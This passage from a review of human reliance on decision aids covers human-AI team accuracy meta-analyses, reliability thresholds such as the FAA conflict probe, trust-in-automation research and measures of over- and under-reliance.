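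In the last experiment, Carragher and Hancock placed the system's errors on easy pairs, which more than 89% of unaided participants judge correctly. Participants often left these errors uncorrected and overruled many of the system's correct answers, even though these conditions should have been ideal for human oversight. In *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task*, Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the five experiments and again found that performance was closest to the least efficient models.

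### When the person and the aid make the same errors

The gains in the table depend on independent errors. In practice, a blurred image is hard for a person and for an algorithm, and both may then go wrong together. If r is the correlation between the noise in their evidence, the best joint sensitivity is

d′ = √[(d′₁² + d′₂² − 2r d′₁d′₂) / (1 − r²)]

In the example, a correlation of 0.25 reduces the best possible accuracy from 95.1% to 93.7%. At about 0.5, optimal weighting does no better than the aid alone. At higher correlations, the person's evidence would help only if someone counted it against the answer it suggests, which is hardly practical.

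*When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) makes the stronger claim that once errors are correlated above a certain threshold, no rule based on the two parties' answers and confidence can beat the better party. Its simple formula for the threshold holds only when the parties are equally accurate and do little better than chance. The claim also looks too strong for equally accurate parties, because averaging their evidence gives a sensitivity of d′√[2/(1 + r)], an improvement whenever the correlation r is below 1. It is safer to conclude that shared errors shrink the possible gain, and that a weak partner soon adds nothing as the correlation rises.

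People and algorithms share some errors. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten datasets on tasks ranging from skin cancer diagnosis to deepfake detection. It examined cases where one person and an AI had disagreed, and how a second person who had not seen the AI's answer judged them. The second person agreed with the AI in 71% of the cases where it was right, but also in 53% of those where it was wrong. The cases the AI got wrong were evidently hard for people too.

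Combining human and machine judgements can improve accuracy even when people and machines share some errors. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of over 40,000 diagnoses of more than 2,100 written cases. Adding a language model to a group of doctors, or a doctor to a group of models, noticeably improved accuracy because people and models tended to err in different ways. But the researchers combined diagnoses that doctors and models had made separately, so nobody had to decide whether to accept advice.

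### Teams compared with the better party alone

The buyer of a decision aid may want to know whether staff will do better with it than without it, or whether staff and aid together will do better than either alone. Staff may improve with the aid yet still do no better than it would alone.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It compared performance using Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in units of the standard deviation. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

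The outcome depended heavily on which party was better to begin with. When people were more accurate than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was more accurate, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One set of experiments with the same design and equally accurate AI illustrates this:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
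| Classifying bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust advice on it. This hypothesis fits both rows, but the face matching experiments are evidence against a simple version of it. In the first experiment, participants who were better at matching faces without the system did not gain more from using it.

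These experiments mostly predate current language models. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect among its studies from 2022 and 2023, which might have been an early sign of improvement.

Later evidence does not support this. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to search the literature and extract the data. In 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, people working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). Only 171 results allowed a comparison with whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, and in these the combination did worse by a wider margin than in the earlier analysis (g = −0.35). Leaving out eight unusual experiments narrowed the gap to g = −0.20. The gain over people alone may be overstated, because smaller experiments reported larger effects. The analysis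 covers only peer-reviewed papers, so many of the models in it are older than those now in use.

In medicine the direct evidence is still limited. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found only ten eligible peer-reviewed studies up to June 2025. Scores for diagnosis and management rose by about five percentage points when clinicians used a language model, but this estimate came from two studies, and the likely range for a new setting ran from a large loss to a large gain. In studies that also tested the model alone, clinicians using the model did not always do better than it did.

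*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 46 dermatology physicians answered questions alone, then saw a language model's answer with its sources and decided again. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. The published counts imply that the model was right in 87.5% of the same decisions, so the physicians would have been more accurate if they had always copied its answer. They did better than if they had chosen at random between their first answer and the model's, which would have given about 79%.

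d′ can also measure how well people tell good advice from bad, if accepting correct advice counts as a hit, as it did in Tatasciore and colleagues' experiment. When the physicians were wrong and the model was right, they switched to its answer 64% of the time. When they were right and it was wrong, they gave up their own answer 35% of the time. Together these rates correspond to a d′ of about 0.7. In Berger and colleagues' datasets, people accepted correct opposing advice in only 34% of cases and incorrect opposing advice in 20%, for a d′ of about 0.4. Both figures are rough, because they pool different people and cases, but they indicate weak discrimination. People with a d′ this low can't avoid one kind of error without making many more of the other.

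To get around this problem, Berger and colleagues propose that a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they disagree, a second person decides without seeing the AI's answer. In their calculations, this beat ordinary AI advice in all ten datasets, by 4.5 percentage points overall. The method confirmed more of the AI's correct answers but rejected fewer of its errors, which was a net gain because the AI was right in 77% of cases. It needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases. It also relies on people who can do the task unaided, and it did worse than advice with explanations in some comparisons on fake hotel reviews, where people alone were barely better than chance.

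Better information about the AI's confidence may also help. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) tested several AIs that were all right 66% of the time but differed in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The better the confidence separated them, the more often people using the AI beat both the AI alone and their own unaided score. By contrast, people ignored the strength number with the coloured images. There the aid was much more accurate than its users, and they had to work out for themselves what a given number meant.

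Some combinations of person and machine outperform whichever of the two does better alone. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people managed stock using a conventional algorithm's recommendations, which they received either directly or after a language model had revised them. People with the revised recommendations scored about 10% higher than the better of two alternatives: people using the algorithm alone, and the language model using the algorithm without a person. This advantage is an average over three simulated demand patterns.

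Dividing the work may also help. In their 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. They caution that the comparison is exploratory, since such experiments may differ from the rest in other ways. In most decision support, the person and the aid judge the same question, so any gain depends on the person knowing which of the two answers to believe.

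## How accurate an aid must be before it helps

An aid that is sometimes wrong can still improve people's decisions if its correct advice prevents more errors than its incorrect advice causes. The break-even point is the reliability above which people do better with the aid than without it.

### The break-even formula

Suppose people working alone make errors in a share e₀ of cases. With an aid, they make errors in a share e₁ of the cases where the aid is right and e₂ of the cases where it is wrong. If the aid's reliability is r, their overall error rate is

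r × e₁ + (1 − r) × e₂

The aid reduces errors if this is less than e₀, which is true when

r > (e₂ − e₀) / (e₂ − e₁)

For example, people might make errors in 20% of cases when working alone, 5% when given correct advice and 50% when given incorrect advice. The accuracy threshold for the aid is then 0.30/0.45, or about 0.67.

This calculation treats all errors as equally harmful, but errors made when the advice is wrong may do more harm than others, as in the icing example. If such an error does three times as much harm as any other, 3e₂ replaces e₂ in the formula, and the threshold rises to 1.30/1.45, or about 0.90.

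| Reliability of the aid | Errors per 1,000 cases | Cost per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | 200 | 200 |
| 60% | 230 | 630 |
| 70% | 185 | 485 |
| 80% | 140 | 340 |
| 90% | 95 | 195 |

With an 80% reliable aid, people would make 30% fewer errors, but the total cost of their errors would be 70% higher. An aid can therefore improve performance while reducing safety.

The threshold also depends on how people use the advice. If they always follow it, e₁ is 0 and e₂ is 1, so the aid only has to be more accurate than they are. If they check so well that wrong advice never misleads them, e₂ equals e₀ and even a poor aid can't increase their errors. There is also no threshold for the ideal user in signal detection theory, who gives weak advice little weight. Any break-even point found in an experiment therefore partly reflects how badly people use poor advice.

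### The 70% threshold

In 2007, Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon used published experiments to estimate how reliable an aid must be before it helps. They took 35 comparisons of aided and unaided performance from 20 studies. Participants had the same raw data with and without the aid, and they knew that the aid could be wrong. Wickens and Dixon scored a comparison 1 if the aid significantly improved performance, −1 if it significantly worsened it, and 0 otherwise. They gave a few comparisons 2 or −2, in studies that tested several levels of reliability.

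Wickens and Dixon then fitted a straight line to the scores. More reliable aids had better scores, and the line crossed zero at a reliability of 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of 63% to 77%. The scoring was crude because statistical significance depends on the number of participants as well as the size of the effect. A trivial benefit in a large experiment could therefore score 1 when a large benefit in a small experiment scored 0.

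An aid below the threshold can do harm if people follow it instead of ignoring it. Wickens and Colcombe note in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* that people may keep depending on such an aid even when they would do better without its advice. One reason is that following even a poor aid leaves more attention for other work.

### The FAA's conflict probe

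The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) needed such a threshold for a real tool. Its controllers for traffic between airports have two aids that predict a loss of separation, which occurs when two aircraft come within 5 nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically of each other. The conflict alert projects each aircraft's current speed and heading two to three minutes ahead. The conflict probe also uses flight plans and cleared routes, and looks up to 20 minutes ahead. The probe marks an aircraft with a red number if it predicts a loss of separation, and with a yellow number if only the margins of error around the predicted paths come too close.

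These numbers appeared only on a secondary display, which a controller working alone under pressure would probably rarely look at. The FAA wanted to show them on the main radar display too, but controllers generally believed that the probe gave far too many false or nuisance alerts, and the agency worried that these alerts would distract controllers from the traffic. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, tried to establish how accurate the probe had to be and whether it was accurate enough.

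To answer the first question, they repeated Wickens and Dixon's analysis with stricter methods. They counted 16 studies in the earlier review rather than 20, kept nine of them and added three. For each of 34 comparisons, they calculated the size of the aid's effect in standard deviations instead of scoring its significance. Their line was

effect = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64

The estimated effect of an aid crosses zero at a reliability of 0.65, close to the earlier result. But when Rein and colleagues resampled the data a million times to see how stable this figure was, the 95% interval ran from 0.39 to 0.72. Reliability explained only about a quarter of the variation in the effects. For aids that were between 60% and 71% reliable, the effects ranged from a loss of 2.4 standard deviations to a gain of 3.2.

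The threshold also rested on very little evidence of harm, because only two of the 12 studies found that an aid made performance worse, and both came from the same research group and used similar tasks. Without them, the data would have shown no crossover to estimate. Only one study concerned air traffic control, and most participants were novices at their task. Rein and colleagues warn that experienced controllers already perform so well that even an aid with 80% or 90% reliability might worsen their performance.

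The second question, how accurate the probe was, was just as hard to answer. Controllers resolve most real conflicts before they happen, so FAA engineers had taken recorded traffic from control centres in Washington and Chicago, shifted the flights in time to create conflicts, and run the probe on the result. For Washington, they included every pair of aircraft that came within 25 nautical miles and 4,000 feet of each other, about 17,000 pairs.

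Most of these pairs were never close to a conflict, and the probe was right to stay silent about them. If every such silence counts as a correct rejection, the probe looks excellent. But a controller learns nothing from silence about two aircraft 24 miles apart. Rein and colleagues therefore also calculated a worst case that leaves out all correct rejections:

worst-case reliability = hits / (hits + misses + false alarms)

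| Traffic and version of the probe | Counting all correct rejections | Counting none | True alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, baseline | 91.8% | 10.4% | 10.5% |
| Washington, best result | 96.4% | 19.2% | 19.8% |
| Chicago, baseline | 87.6% | 11.9% | 12.0% |
| Chicago, improved | 94.8% | 24.4% | 24.5% |

The probe was far above the 65% threshold by the first count, but below even the bottom of the confidence interval by the second. The studies behind the threshold counted correct rejections inconsistently, so they did not settle which figure to use. Rein and colleagues drew no conclusion about the probe and recommended asking controllers which pairs of aircraft they would want to know about. The improved versions cut false alarms in the Washington traffic from about nine per true alert to four, but the meta-analysis found no reliable link between the share of alerts that were true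 and the benefit of an aid.

In *Separation Management Human-in-the-Loop Simulation*, Willems, Masalonis and colleagues (2016) later tried to find the minimum reliability directly by varying the probe's reliability while eight controllers handled traffic. But errors in the setup kept the relevant settings the same in every run, and the alerts were accidentally less reliable than those of the system in service.

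The controllers accepted the probe anyway and found it more useful on the radar display. When its alerts appeared there, they corrected poor altitude clearances in less than half the time. But they disliked the many yellow alerts, and observers thought the controllers had become slightly more inclined to react to the probe than to look for conflicts themselves. All eight controllers belonged to a national team that scrutinises the FAA's control software, so ordinary controllers might respond differently. According to the FAA's *NextGen Accomplishments by Fiscal Year*, the agency added conflict probe and trajectory modelling capabilities to the system in 2024.

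### Why the threshold varies

The conflict probe is an extreme case, but a single percentage can mislead about any aid. One reason is that hazards are usually much rarer at work than in experiments. In Wickens and Colcombe's first experiment, student pilots steered with a joystick while an aid warned them of other aircraft on a collision course. The aid classified 60 of the 80 aircraft correctly, or 75%, and 36 of its 46 warnings were true. But more than half of the aircraft were on a collision course. If only 1% had been, an aid with the same hit and false alarm rates would still have classified 71% of aircraft correctly, but fewer than 3% of its warnings would have been true.

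Task difficulty also matters. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked students in Taiwan to judge whether shapes were closer to a circle or an ellipse. The students worked without an aid, with an aid that was right 82% of the time, and with one that was right 50% of the time, which is no better than guessing.

In the first experiment, each aid had its own session. The better aid raised accuracy on difficult shapes by only about one percentage point over working alone, which could have been chance. In the second experiment, the aids switched at random, and the better one clearly improved accuracy on difficult shapes but not on easy ones. The 50% aid slowed people down but did not significantly reduce accuracy in either experiment, even though it was far below the supposed threshold.

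These results may make the better aid look safer than it is. Zhang and colleagues excluded four of the 36 participants in the first experiment as inattentive because those four were wrong more than half the time when this aid gave bad advice on difficult shapes. But people who follow a reliable aid too readily would make the same errors, and excluding them lowers the measured harm from wrong advice.

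A user's own skill changes the threshold too. If the people in the opening example made errors in only 8% of cases when working without the aid, and nothing else changed, the threshold would rise from 67% to 93%. But skilled people may also be better at resisting wrong advice, which would lower the threshold.

In breast cancer screening, an aid seems to have hurt the best mammogram readers most. *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) reanalysed a British study in which 50 professionals read 180 mammograms, 60 of them from women with cancer. Each person read every case with and without software that marked suspicious areas. The original study had found no significant average effect from the software.

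The reanalysis grouped the readers by how well they distinguished cancers from normal cases, and the cancers by how many readers missed them without the software. With the software, detection of the 45 easier cancers rose by 1.6 percentage points among the 44 less discriminating readers, but detection of the 15 difficult ones fell by 14.5 points among the six most discriminating readers. The drop is a fragile result because it concerns only six people and Povyakalo and colleagues chose the dividing lines after seeing the data. Still, it illustrates how software with one accuracy figure can be above the break-even point for some users and cases and below it for others, even when the average shows no effect.

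### Access to the raw data

People can correct an aid's mistakes only if they can see the evidence and have time to look at it. Schuler's (2024) University of Michigan dissertation, *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, pooled 22 studies in which people used an imperfect alarm while doing another task. When the share of true warnings was 10 percentage points higher, people acted on warnings without checking about 7 points more often and checked about 5 points less often. When the alarm was silent, people also checked less if its silence was more trustworthy.

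This complicates the break-even formula, because e₁ and e₂ change when an aid improves. Suppose the people in the opening example check less because the aid is better, and so make errors 75% of the time when its advice is wrong, instead of 50%. The threshold then rises from 67% to 79%.

In Schuler's data, people switched from mostly checking warnings to mostly accepting them when about 70% of warnings were true. They did the same for silence when it was correct about 60% of the time. Schuler notes that these figures are close to Wickens and Dixon's threshold and infers that people check appropriately. The comparison is weak because the share of warnings that are true is not the same as overall reliability. Schuler's figures also come from only three studies of warnings and two of silence.

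Whether people should check depends on costs. Schuler presents a rule, proposed by Jessie Yang, for someone who can learn the truth by checking. Checking a warning is better than ignoring it if

share of true warnings > cost of checking / (value of a hit + cost of a miss)

and better than accepting it unchecked if

share of true warnings < 1 − cost of checking / (value of a correct rejection + cost of a false alarm)

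If all four outcomes carry equal weight and the effort of checking carries half that weight, people should ignore warnings that are true less than 25% of the time, check those that are true 25% to 75% of the time, and accept the rest. With these weights, controllers should ignore the conflict probe, even in its improved versions. But if a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the 25% threshold falls to 5%, and controllers should check every alert.

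## How trust forms, how it affects reliance and how both are measured

To apply a rule about when to check an aid, users need to know how often it is right, and most don't. They form an impression from what they have seen the aid do, what colleagues say about it and what its makers promise. Trust researchers study how people form this impression and whether it leads them to rely on the aid at the right times.

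### The pasteurisation plant experiments

In the best-known experiments on trust in automation, Muir and Moray (1996) had operators run a simulated milk pasteurisation plant, as reported in *Trust in automation. Part II*. Jieun Lee (2020) later rebuilt the simulation and described how it works in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*. Raw milk flows into a vat, and a pump sends it through a heater. Milk between 70 and 85°C leaves the plant as finished product. Hotter milk burns and goes to waste, and cooler milk returns to the vat. Operators try to pasteurise as much milk as possible without letting the vat run empty. They control the heater by hand, but they can either set the pump's speed themselves or leave it to an automatic controller. The share of time they spend in automatic mode therefore measures their reliance on the controller.

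The experimenters built faults into the pump. In Jieun Lee's version, it could deliver exactly the flow requested, 10% more, or an amount that varied at random around the request. The display of the flow rate could be wrong in the same two ways. After each run, operators rated their trust in the pump and qualities such as its competence and predictability.

Muir and Moray found that operators used the automation when they trusted it and did the work by hand when they distrusted it. Any sign of incompetence lowered trust, even a fault that had no effect on the plant's overall performance. Distrust of one function spread to another function of the same component, but not to a separate component. The more operators trusted the automation, the less closely they watched it. According to Lee and See, a small fault with unpredictable results lowered trust more than a large but constant one. Operators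 can allow for a pump that always runs 10% fast by requesting about 9% less, but they can't correct for random errors this way.

John Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, reports four more experiments with a simulated plant, this time with three automatic controllers. He published much of this work with Moray. The first experiment showed that a fault affects trust over several trials, not all at once. After a brief fault, trust fell and then slowly recovered. When the fault persisted, trust fell until operators understood the problem and learned to work around it, but it did not fully return to its old level. Lee and See suggest this may be because operators who have taken over by hand no longer see the automatic controller at work, so they can't tell that it has improved.

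Lee and See write that a first-order differential equation can describe these changes. If T is trust, T\* is the level that the automation's current performance would eventually produce, and τ is a time constant, the equation is

dT/dt = (T\* − T) / τ

and its solution, starting from trust T₀, is

T(t) = T\* + (T₀ − T\*) × e^(−t/τ)

Suppose an operator's trust is 80 out of 100, a lasting fault lowers T\* to 50, and τ is three trials. Trust will fall to about 72 after one trial, 61 after three and 51 after nine. The operator trusts the automation too much for several trials after the fault appears, and would trust it too little for about as long after a repair. The model can reproduce the incomplete recovery only if T\* stays below its old value after the repair.

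John Lee's second experiment examined self-confidence, meaning how well operators thought they could control the plant by hand. Operators tended to use the automation when their trust in it exceeded their self-confidence, and to work by hand when it did not. A statistical model that combined trust, self-confidence and each operator's personal bias explained between 61% and 87% of the variation in use of the three controllers. This cannot be attributed to trust alone, partly because the model is autoregressive, meaning it also uses values from earlier trials, and people who have just used a controller tend to keep using it. The third experiment confirmed the result with different faults, and showed that the personal biases matched operators' general attitudes to automation.

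People weigh their trust in automation against their confidence in themselves, so they may use automation they consider poor because they expect to do worse by hand, or reject good automation because they overrate their own ability. Lee and See describe a 1993 experiment in which participants had more confidence in themselves than in automation whose performance was based on their own behaviour and was exactly as good. In a study of a navigation aid for drivers, the aid's errors reduced trust and reliance more in a familiar city, where drivers were confident of finding the way themselves.

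Trust and reliance can also reinforce each other. An operator who trusts an automatic controller slightly more than a colleague does may switch it on, see it work and come to trust it more, while the colleague works by hand and learns nothing about it. A small difference in trust may then lead one person to always use the automation and the other never to use it. This is less likely with decision support, because an aid usually displays its advice even to people who ignore it, so they can see when it would have been right unless they have switched it off.

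### A failed replication

Muir adapted a theory of trust between people in close relationships, which holds that trust rests first on a partner's predictability, then on dependability, and finally on faith that they will behave well in situations that have not yet arisen. Muir expected trust in machines to develop in the same order. Jieun Lee reports that Muir and Moray found the reverse, with faith the best predictor of operators' trust at the start, then dependability, and predictability only at the end.

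Jieun Lee repeated the experiment with 12 male students at the University of Tsukuba in Japan, but excluded three because they let the vat run empty. Among the remaining nine, dependability was the best predictor of trust at every stage. *Revisiting human-machine trust*, a journal article from the same group (Lee, Yamani and colleagues, 2021), also reports that faith was not the best predictor. FORRT's *Trust in automation. Part II*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records the outcome as a failed replication.

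The replication casts doubt on the order in which trust develops, but it does not firmly establish a different one. It had only nine participants, and its questions overlap. For dependability, students rated how far they could "count on the pump to do its job", and for overall trust, how far they trusted the pump. Answers to such similar questions will correlate whatever trust consists of. The replication still found a moderate link between trust and use, with a correlation of 0.31 between trust and the time spent in automatic mode.

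### Lee and See's model

Lee and See's model allows either order, because they treat performance, process and purpose as kinds of information on which people can base their trust rather than as successive stages.

Performance is what the automation does and how reliably it does it. Process is how it works and whether its method suits the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether someone is using it as they intended. A nurse might trust a sepsis alert because it caught the last three cases on the ward, because she knows which vital signs it combines and finds the method sensible, or because the hospital introduced it for patients like these. New users haven't yet seen the automation perform, so a written statement of its purpose may be their only basis for trust. This would explain why faith came first in Muir and Moray's experiment, where operators had read a description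 of what the automation was for.

Trust tends to be more stable when it rests on several kinds of information. If the nurse knows only the alert's record, one bad week may destroy their trust. A nurse who also understands the method may see that the false alarms all came from patients on a particular drug, and keep trusting the alert for everyone else. These kinds of information can also conflict. A manager who introduces an alert "to support nurses" and then uses it to justify cutting staff gives nurses a reason to distrust it, however accurate it is.

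Lee and See also distinguish three ways in which people turn information into trust:

- In the analytic process, they weigh evidence about what the automation has done and what might happen if they rely on it.
- In the analogical process, they judge it by its category or reputation, such as whether it is an approved device or what colleagues say about it.
- In the affective process, they respond emotionally when it meets or violates their expectations.

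Lee and See consider the affective process the most influential. Some of their evidence comes from gambling experiments, in which healthy people began to avoid risky choices before they could say the choices were risky, while patients with damage to the front of the brain did not. These experiments did not involve automation, so they only make it plausible that feelings guide reliance on it. The evidence for the analogical process is more direct. In a 1995 experiment, people responded more slowly to warnings after false alarms, but rumours that understated how often false alarms occurred counteracted this effect.

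Lee and See describe a sequence from belief to attitude, intention and behaviour, in which trust is only the attitude. When people form an intention to use automation, they also consider their workload, the risk, their self-confidence and the effort of using it. They may even use a system they doubt in order to find out how it behaves. Even if they intend to use a system, a mistake in setting it up can stop them.

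The model is more useful for organising findings than for predicting them, because it includes so many influences, without weighting them, that almost any behaviour fits it. Lee and See noted that very little research had examined how individual, organisational and cultural context affects trust in automation.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Trust is useful if it matches what the automation can do. Lee and See call this match calibration. Trust that exceeds capability is overtrust, and trust that falls short of it is distrust. Resolution is how much trust varies when capability varies. With poor resolution, large differences in capability produce only small differences in trust.

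A person can be well calibrated on average and still have poor resolution. In an invented example, an aid diagnoses four equally common types of fault in a plant:

| Type of fault | Aid is correct | Operator expects it to be correct |
|---|---|---|
| Pump | 95% | 78% |
| Valve | 85% | 76% |
| Sensor | 65% | 74% |
| Power supply | 55% | 72% |
| Average | 75% | 75% |

The operator's average expectation is exactly right, but their expectations vary by only six percentage points across fault types, while the aid's accuracy varies by 40. Suppose the operator can diagnose 70% of faults of any type without help, and uses whichever source seems better. Since they expect the aid to be at least 72% accurate on every type, they will follow it every time and get 300 of 400 diagnoses right. With better resolution, they would follow the aid on pumps and valves, use their own judgement on sensors and power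 supplies, and get 320 right. Telling this operator that the aid is 75% accurate would not help, because they already believe it.

Specificity can be functional or temporal. Functional specificity is how far trust attaches to a particular function or mode instead of the whole system. An operator who expected the aid to be right 75% of the time on every type of fault would have no functional specificity. Temporal specificity is how closely trust follows changes in capability, which the constant τ describes in the equation above. If the valve sensors fail on Monday and the operator still trusts valve diagnoses on Thursday, the operator's temporal specificity is poor.

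### Personality, situation and experience

In a widely used 2015 review of studies from 2002 to 2013, Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir set out where differences in trust come from. As Jieun Lee summarises their work, they divided trust into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's lasting tendency to trust automation, which may vary with culture, age, gender and personality. Situational trust depends on circumstances, such as workload and risk, and on the person's current state, including mood and self-confidence. Learned trust comes from knowledge of the system. Part of it forms before first use, from the system's reputation or from similar products, and the rest changes as the person sees how the system performs.

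The division is useful because each layer requires a different response. An employer can change learned trust by letting staff practise with an aid, and situational trust by reducing workload, but can do little about dispositional trust. But the layers are hard to separate in practice. Self-confidence, for example, counts as situational but also grows with experience.

A trusting disposition does not necessarily lead to misuse. Lee and See describe a 1993 experiment that used a questionnaire to measure people's general tendency to trust automation. In one condition, high scorers detected 53% of the automation's failures and low scorers only 19%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what the automation can do, though this needs further study. Whatever the explanation, the result is a reason not to use such questionnaires to select suitably sceptical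 staff.

### Trust in decision aids

Operators in the pasteurisation plant handed a job over to automation, whereas users of decision aids receive advice and still have to make each decision. In studies by Dzindolet and colleagues, students used decision aids while looking for camouflaged soldiers, and seeing an aid make errors led them to distrust even reliable aids.

The students may have expected too much of the aid at first. Lee and See cite earlier work by the same researchers in which people who expected an aid to be perfect rejected it when it made mistakes. In Lee and See's terms, explaining why the aid might err told the students about its process, but it raised their trust and reliance without improving calibration.

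What people say about an aid can also differ from what they do. According to Lee and See, Dzindolet's group found in 2002 that people were more likely to reject help from an automated aid than from a human, although they said they preferred the automated aid.

In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, Wiczorek and Meyer (2019) tested whether users of a decision aid weigh trust against self-confidence. Eighty students at Tel Aviv University played quality inspectors and used the length of bars on a screen to judge whether products were faulty. Without an aid, their sensitivity (d′) was 1.79, which corresponds to about 81% correct answers. Half then worked with an aid that was right 90% of the time, and half with one that was right 70% of the time. Half of each group learned after every decision whether they had been right.

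On a five-point scale, the students rated their confidence in their own decisions at 3.5 on average. After some training with the aids, they rated their trust in the better aid at 3.4 and in the poorer one at 2.5. Students with the poorer aid let it influence them, and their sensitivity fell to 1.6. They would have ignored the aid if they had only compared their trust in it with their confidence in themselves. Students with the better aid reached a sensitivity of 2.0 without feedback, which was not significantly better than working alone, and 2.5 with feedback. The better aid's own sensitivity was 2.6.

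Trust after training correlated with reliance on the aid's "pass" signals (0.31) and with sensitivity (0.32), but not significantly with following its "sort out" signals. Confidence did not correlate significantly with any of these. Wiczorek and Meyer conclude that trust predicts behaviour and performance while confidence does not. But a correlation of 0.31 accounts for less than 10% of the variation in reliance, and even this may overstate the effect of trust, because the analysis pooled the two aids. Students with the better aid trusted it more, relied on it more and performed better, which would produce a correlation even if trust had no effect on behaviour among users of the same aid.

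Feedback made students follow both aids more but did not significantly change their trust ratings, so people can change how they use advice without reporting a change in trust. Wiczorek and Meyer suspect that the students saw the task as teamwork and so felt obliged to use a poor aid, and to contribute their own judgement even when a good aid didn't need it. The experiment did not test this explanation.

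These results do not necessarily contradict the pasteurisation experiments. An operator has to choose between automatic and manual control of a pump, and comparing trust with self-confidence is a natural way to decide. An inspector, however, can give advice a little weight without fully accepting it. Comparing trust with self-confidence may therefore be a better description of how people delegate a task than of how they weigh advice.

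### Trust among railway signallers

Most of this research used students who had used the automation for a few hours. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, studied 21 British railway signallers, all with at least five years' experience of Automated Route Setting. This system uses the timetable to set routes for trains and decides which train goes first when some run late. It is closer to automatic control than to advice, but signallers monitor it and can intervene at any time by blocking it on a stretch of track or setting a route before it does.

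An observer sat with each signaller for 90 minutes during the evening peak and recorded their activity every five seconds. On average, signallers spent 48% of their time just monitoring and 9% intervening, though intervening ranged from 1% to 19%. The signallers then rated their agreement with 19 statements about the system. Balfe and colleagues compared signallers who intervened more with those who intervened less at the same workstation, where the traffic should have been almost identical.

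Signallers who intervened less were more likely to agree that they trusted the system and understood how it worked and why it made its decisions. Ratings of the system's competence did not differ between the groups. Balfe and colleagues suggest that understanding may matter more than competence in real safety-critical systems, contrary to most laboratory findings.

The data don't fully support that conclusion. The signallers all agreed that the system performed well in normal conditions, and they strongly disagreed that it did so during disruption. Because they answered alike, their answers can't explain why some intervened more than others, however much competence matters. The comparison of high and low intervention also involved only about 13 people. It covered 19 statements for each of three kinds of activity and found nine statistically significant differences, when about three would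 be expected by chance. One signaller, observed twice at the same workstation on days without problems, intervened far more on one day than on the other, so some of the differences between people may have been due to the day each was observed.

The study shows how experts can use automation they consider inferior to themselves. Most of the signallers rated the system as less competent than a signaller, and their average trust in it was neutral. Yet a signaller chose not to use it in only one of the 24 observation sessions. In the other sessions, signallers left most routes to the system and intervened where they expected it to do badly. A single trust score does not capture this pattern because it averages over situations that signallers treat differently.

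### Questionnaires and agreement rates

Researchers usually measure trust with questionnaires, which can be as short as the single question that Wiczorek and Meyer used or as long as the signallers' 19 statements. Questionnaires are cheap and can measure trust before anyone has used the aid. But a rating of four out of five does not mean that the person expects the aid to be right 80% of the time, so researchers cannot tell from the rating alone whether trust is too high. They can get round this by asking people how many of the next 100 recommendations they expect to be correct, although that measures a belief about performance rather than trust as a whole.

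Behavioural measures record what people do with the advice. The agreement rate is the share of final decisions that match the aid's. Its weakness is that people often agree with an aid because they had already reached the same answer. The switch rate avoids this problem by measuring how often people who first disagreed with the aid changed to its answer.

Wiczorek and Meyer used a measure from signal detection theory. They compared each person's criterion (c), the willingness to report a signal, with and without the aid's advice:

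compliance = c (alone) − c (after a warning)

reliance = c (after no warning) − c (alone)

Here reliance is used in the narrower sense of accepting the aid's indication that nothing is wrong. With feedback, both measures were about 1.1 or 1.2 for the better aid and about half that for the poorer one. They show how much the advice influences people, but a large influence can be good or bad, and a researcher has to know when the advice was right to tell which.

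### Case-by-case measures

In an invented example, three people each judge the same 100 cases, which have two possible answers each. For each case, they answer alone, see the aid's advice and then give a final answer. Each person's first answer is right in 70 cases, and the aid is right in 80.

| First answer | Advice | Cases | Anna ends with the aid's answer | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
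| Right | Right | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 16 | 12 | 20 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The simplest case-by-case measures cover all the advice:

over-reliance = wrong advice accepted / all wrong advice

under-reliance = correct advice rejected / all correct advice

In 2023, Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed a pair of measures that leave out the cases in which the person and the aid agreed from the start:

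relative AI reliance = wrong first answers changed to correct advice / all cases with a wrong first answer and correct advice

relative self-reliance = correct first answers kept against wrong advice / all cases with a correct first answer and wrong advice

| Measure | Anna | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 88% | 88% | 100% |
| Switch rate | 60% | 60% | 100% |
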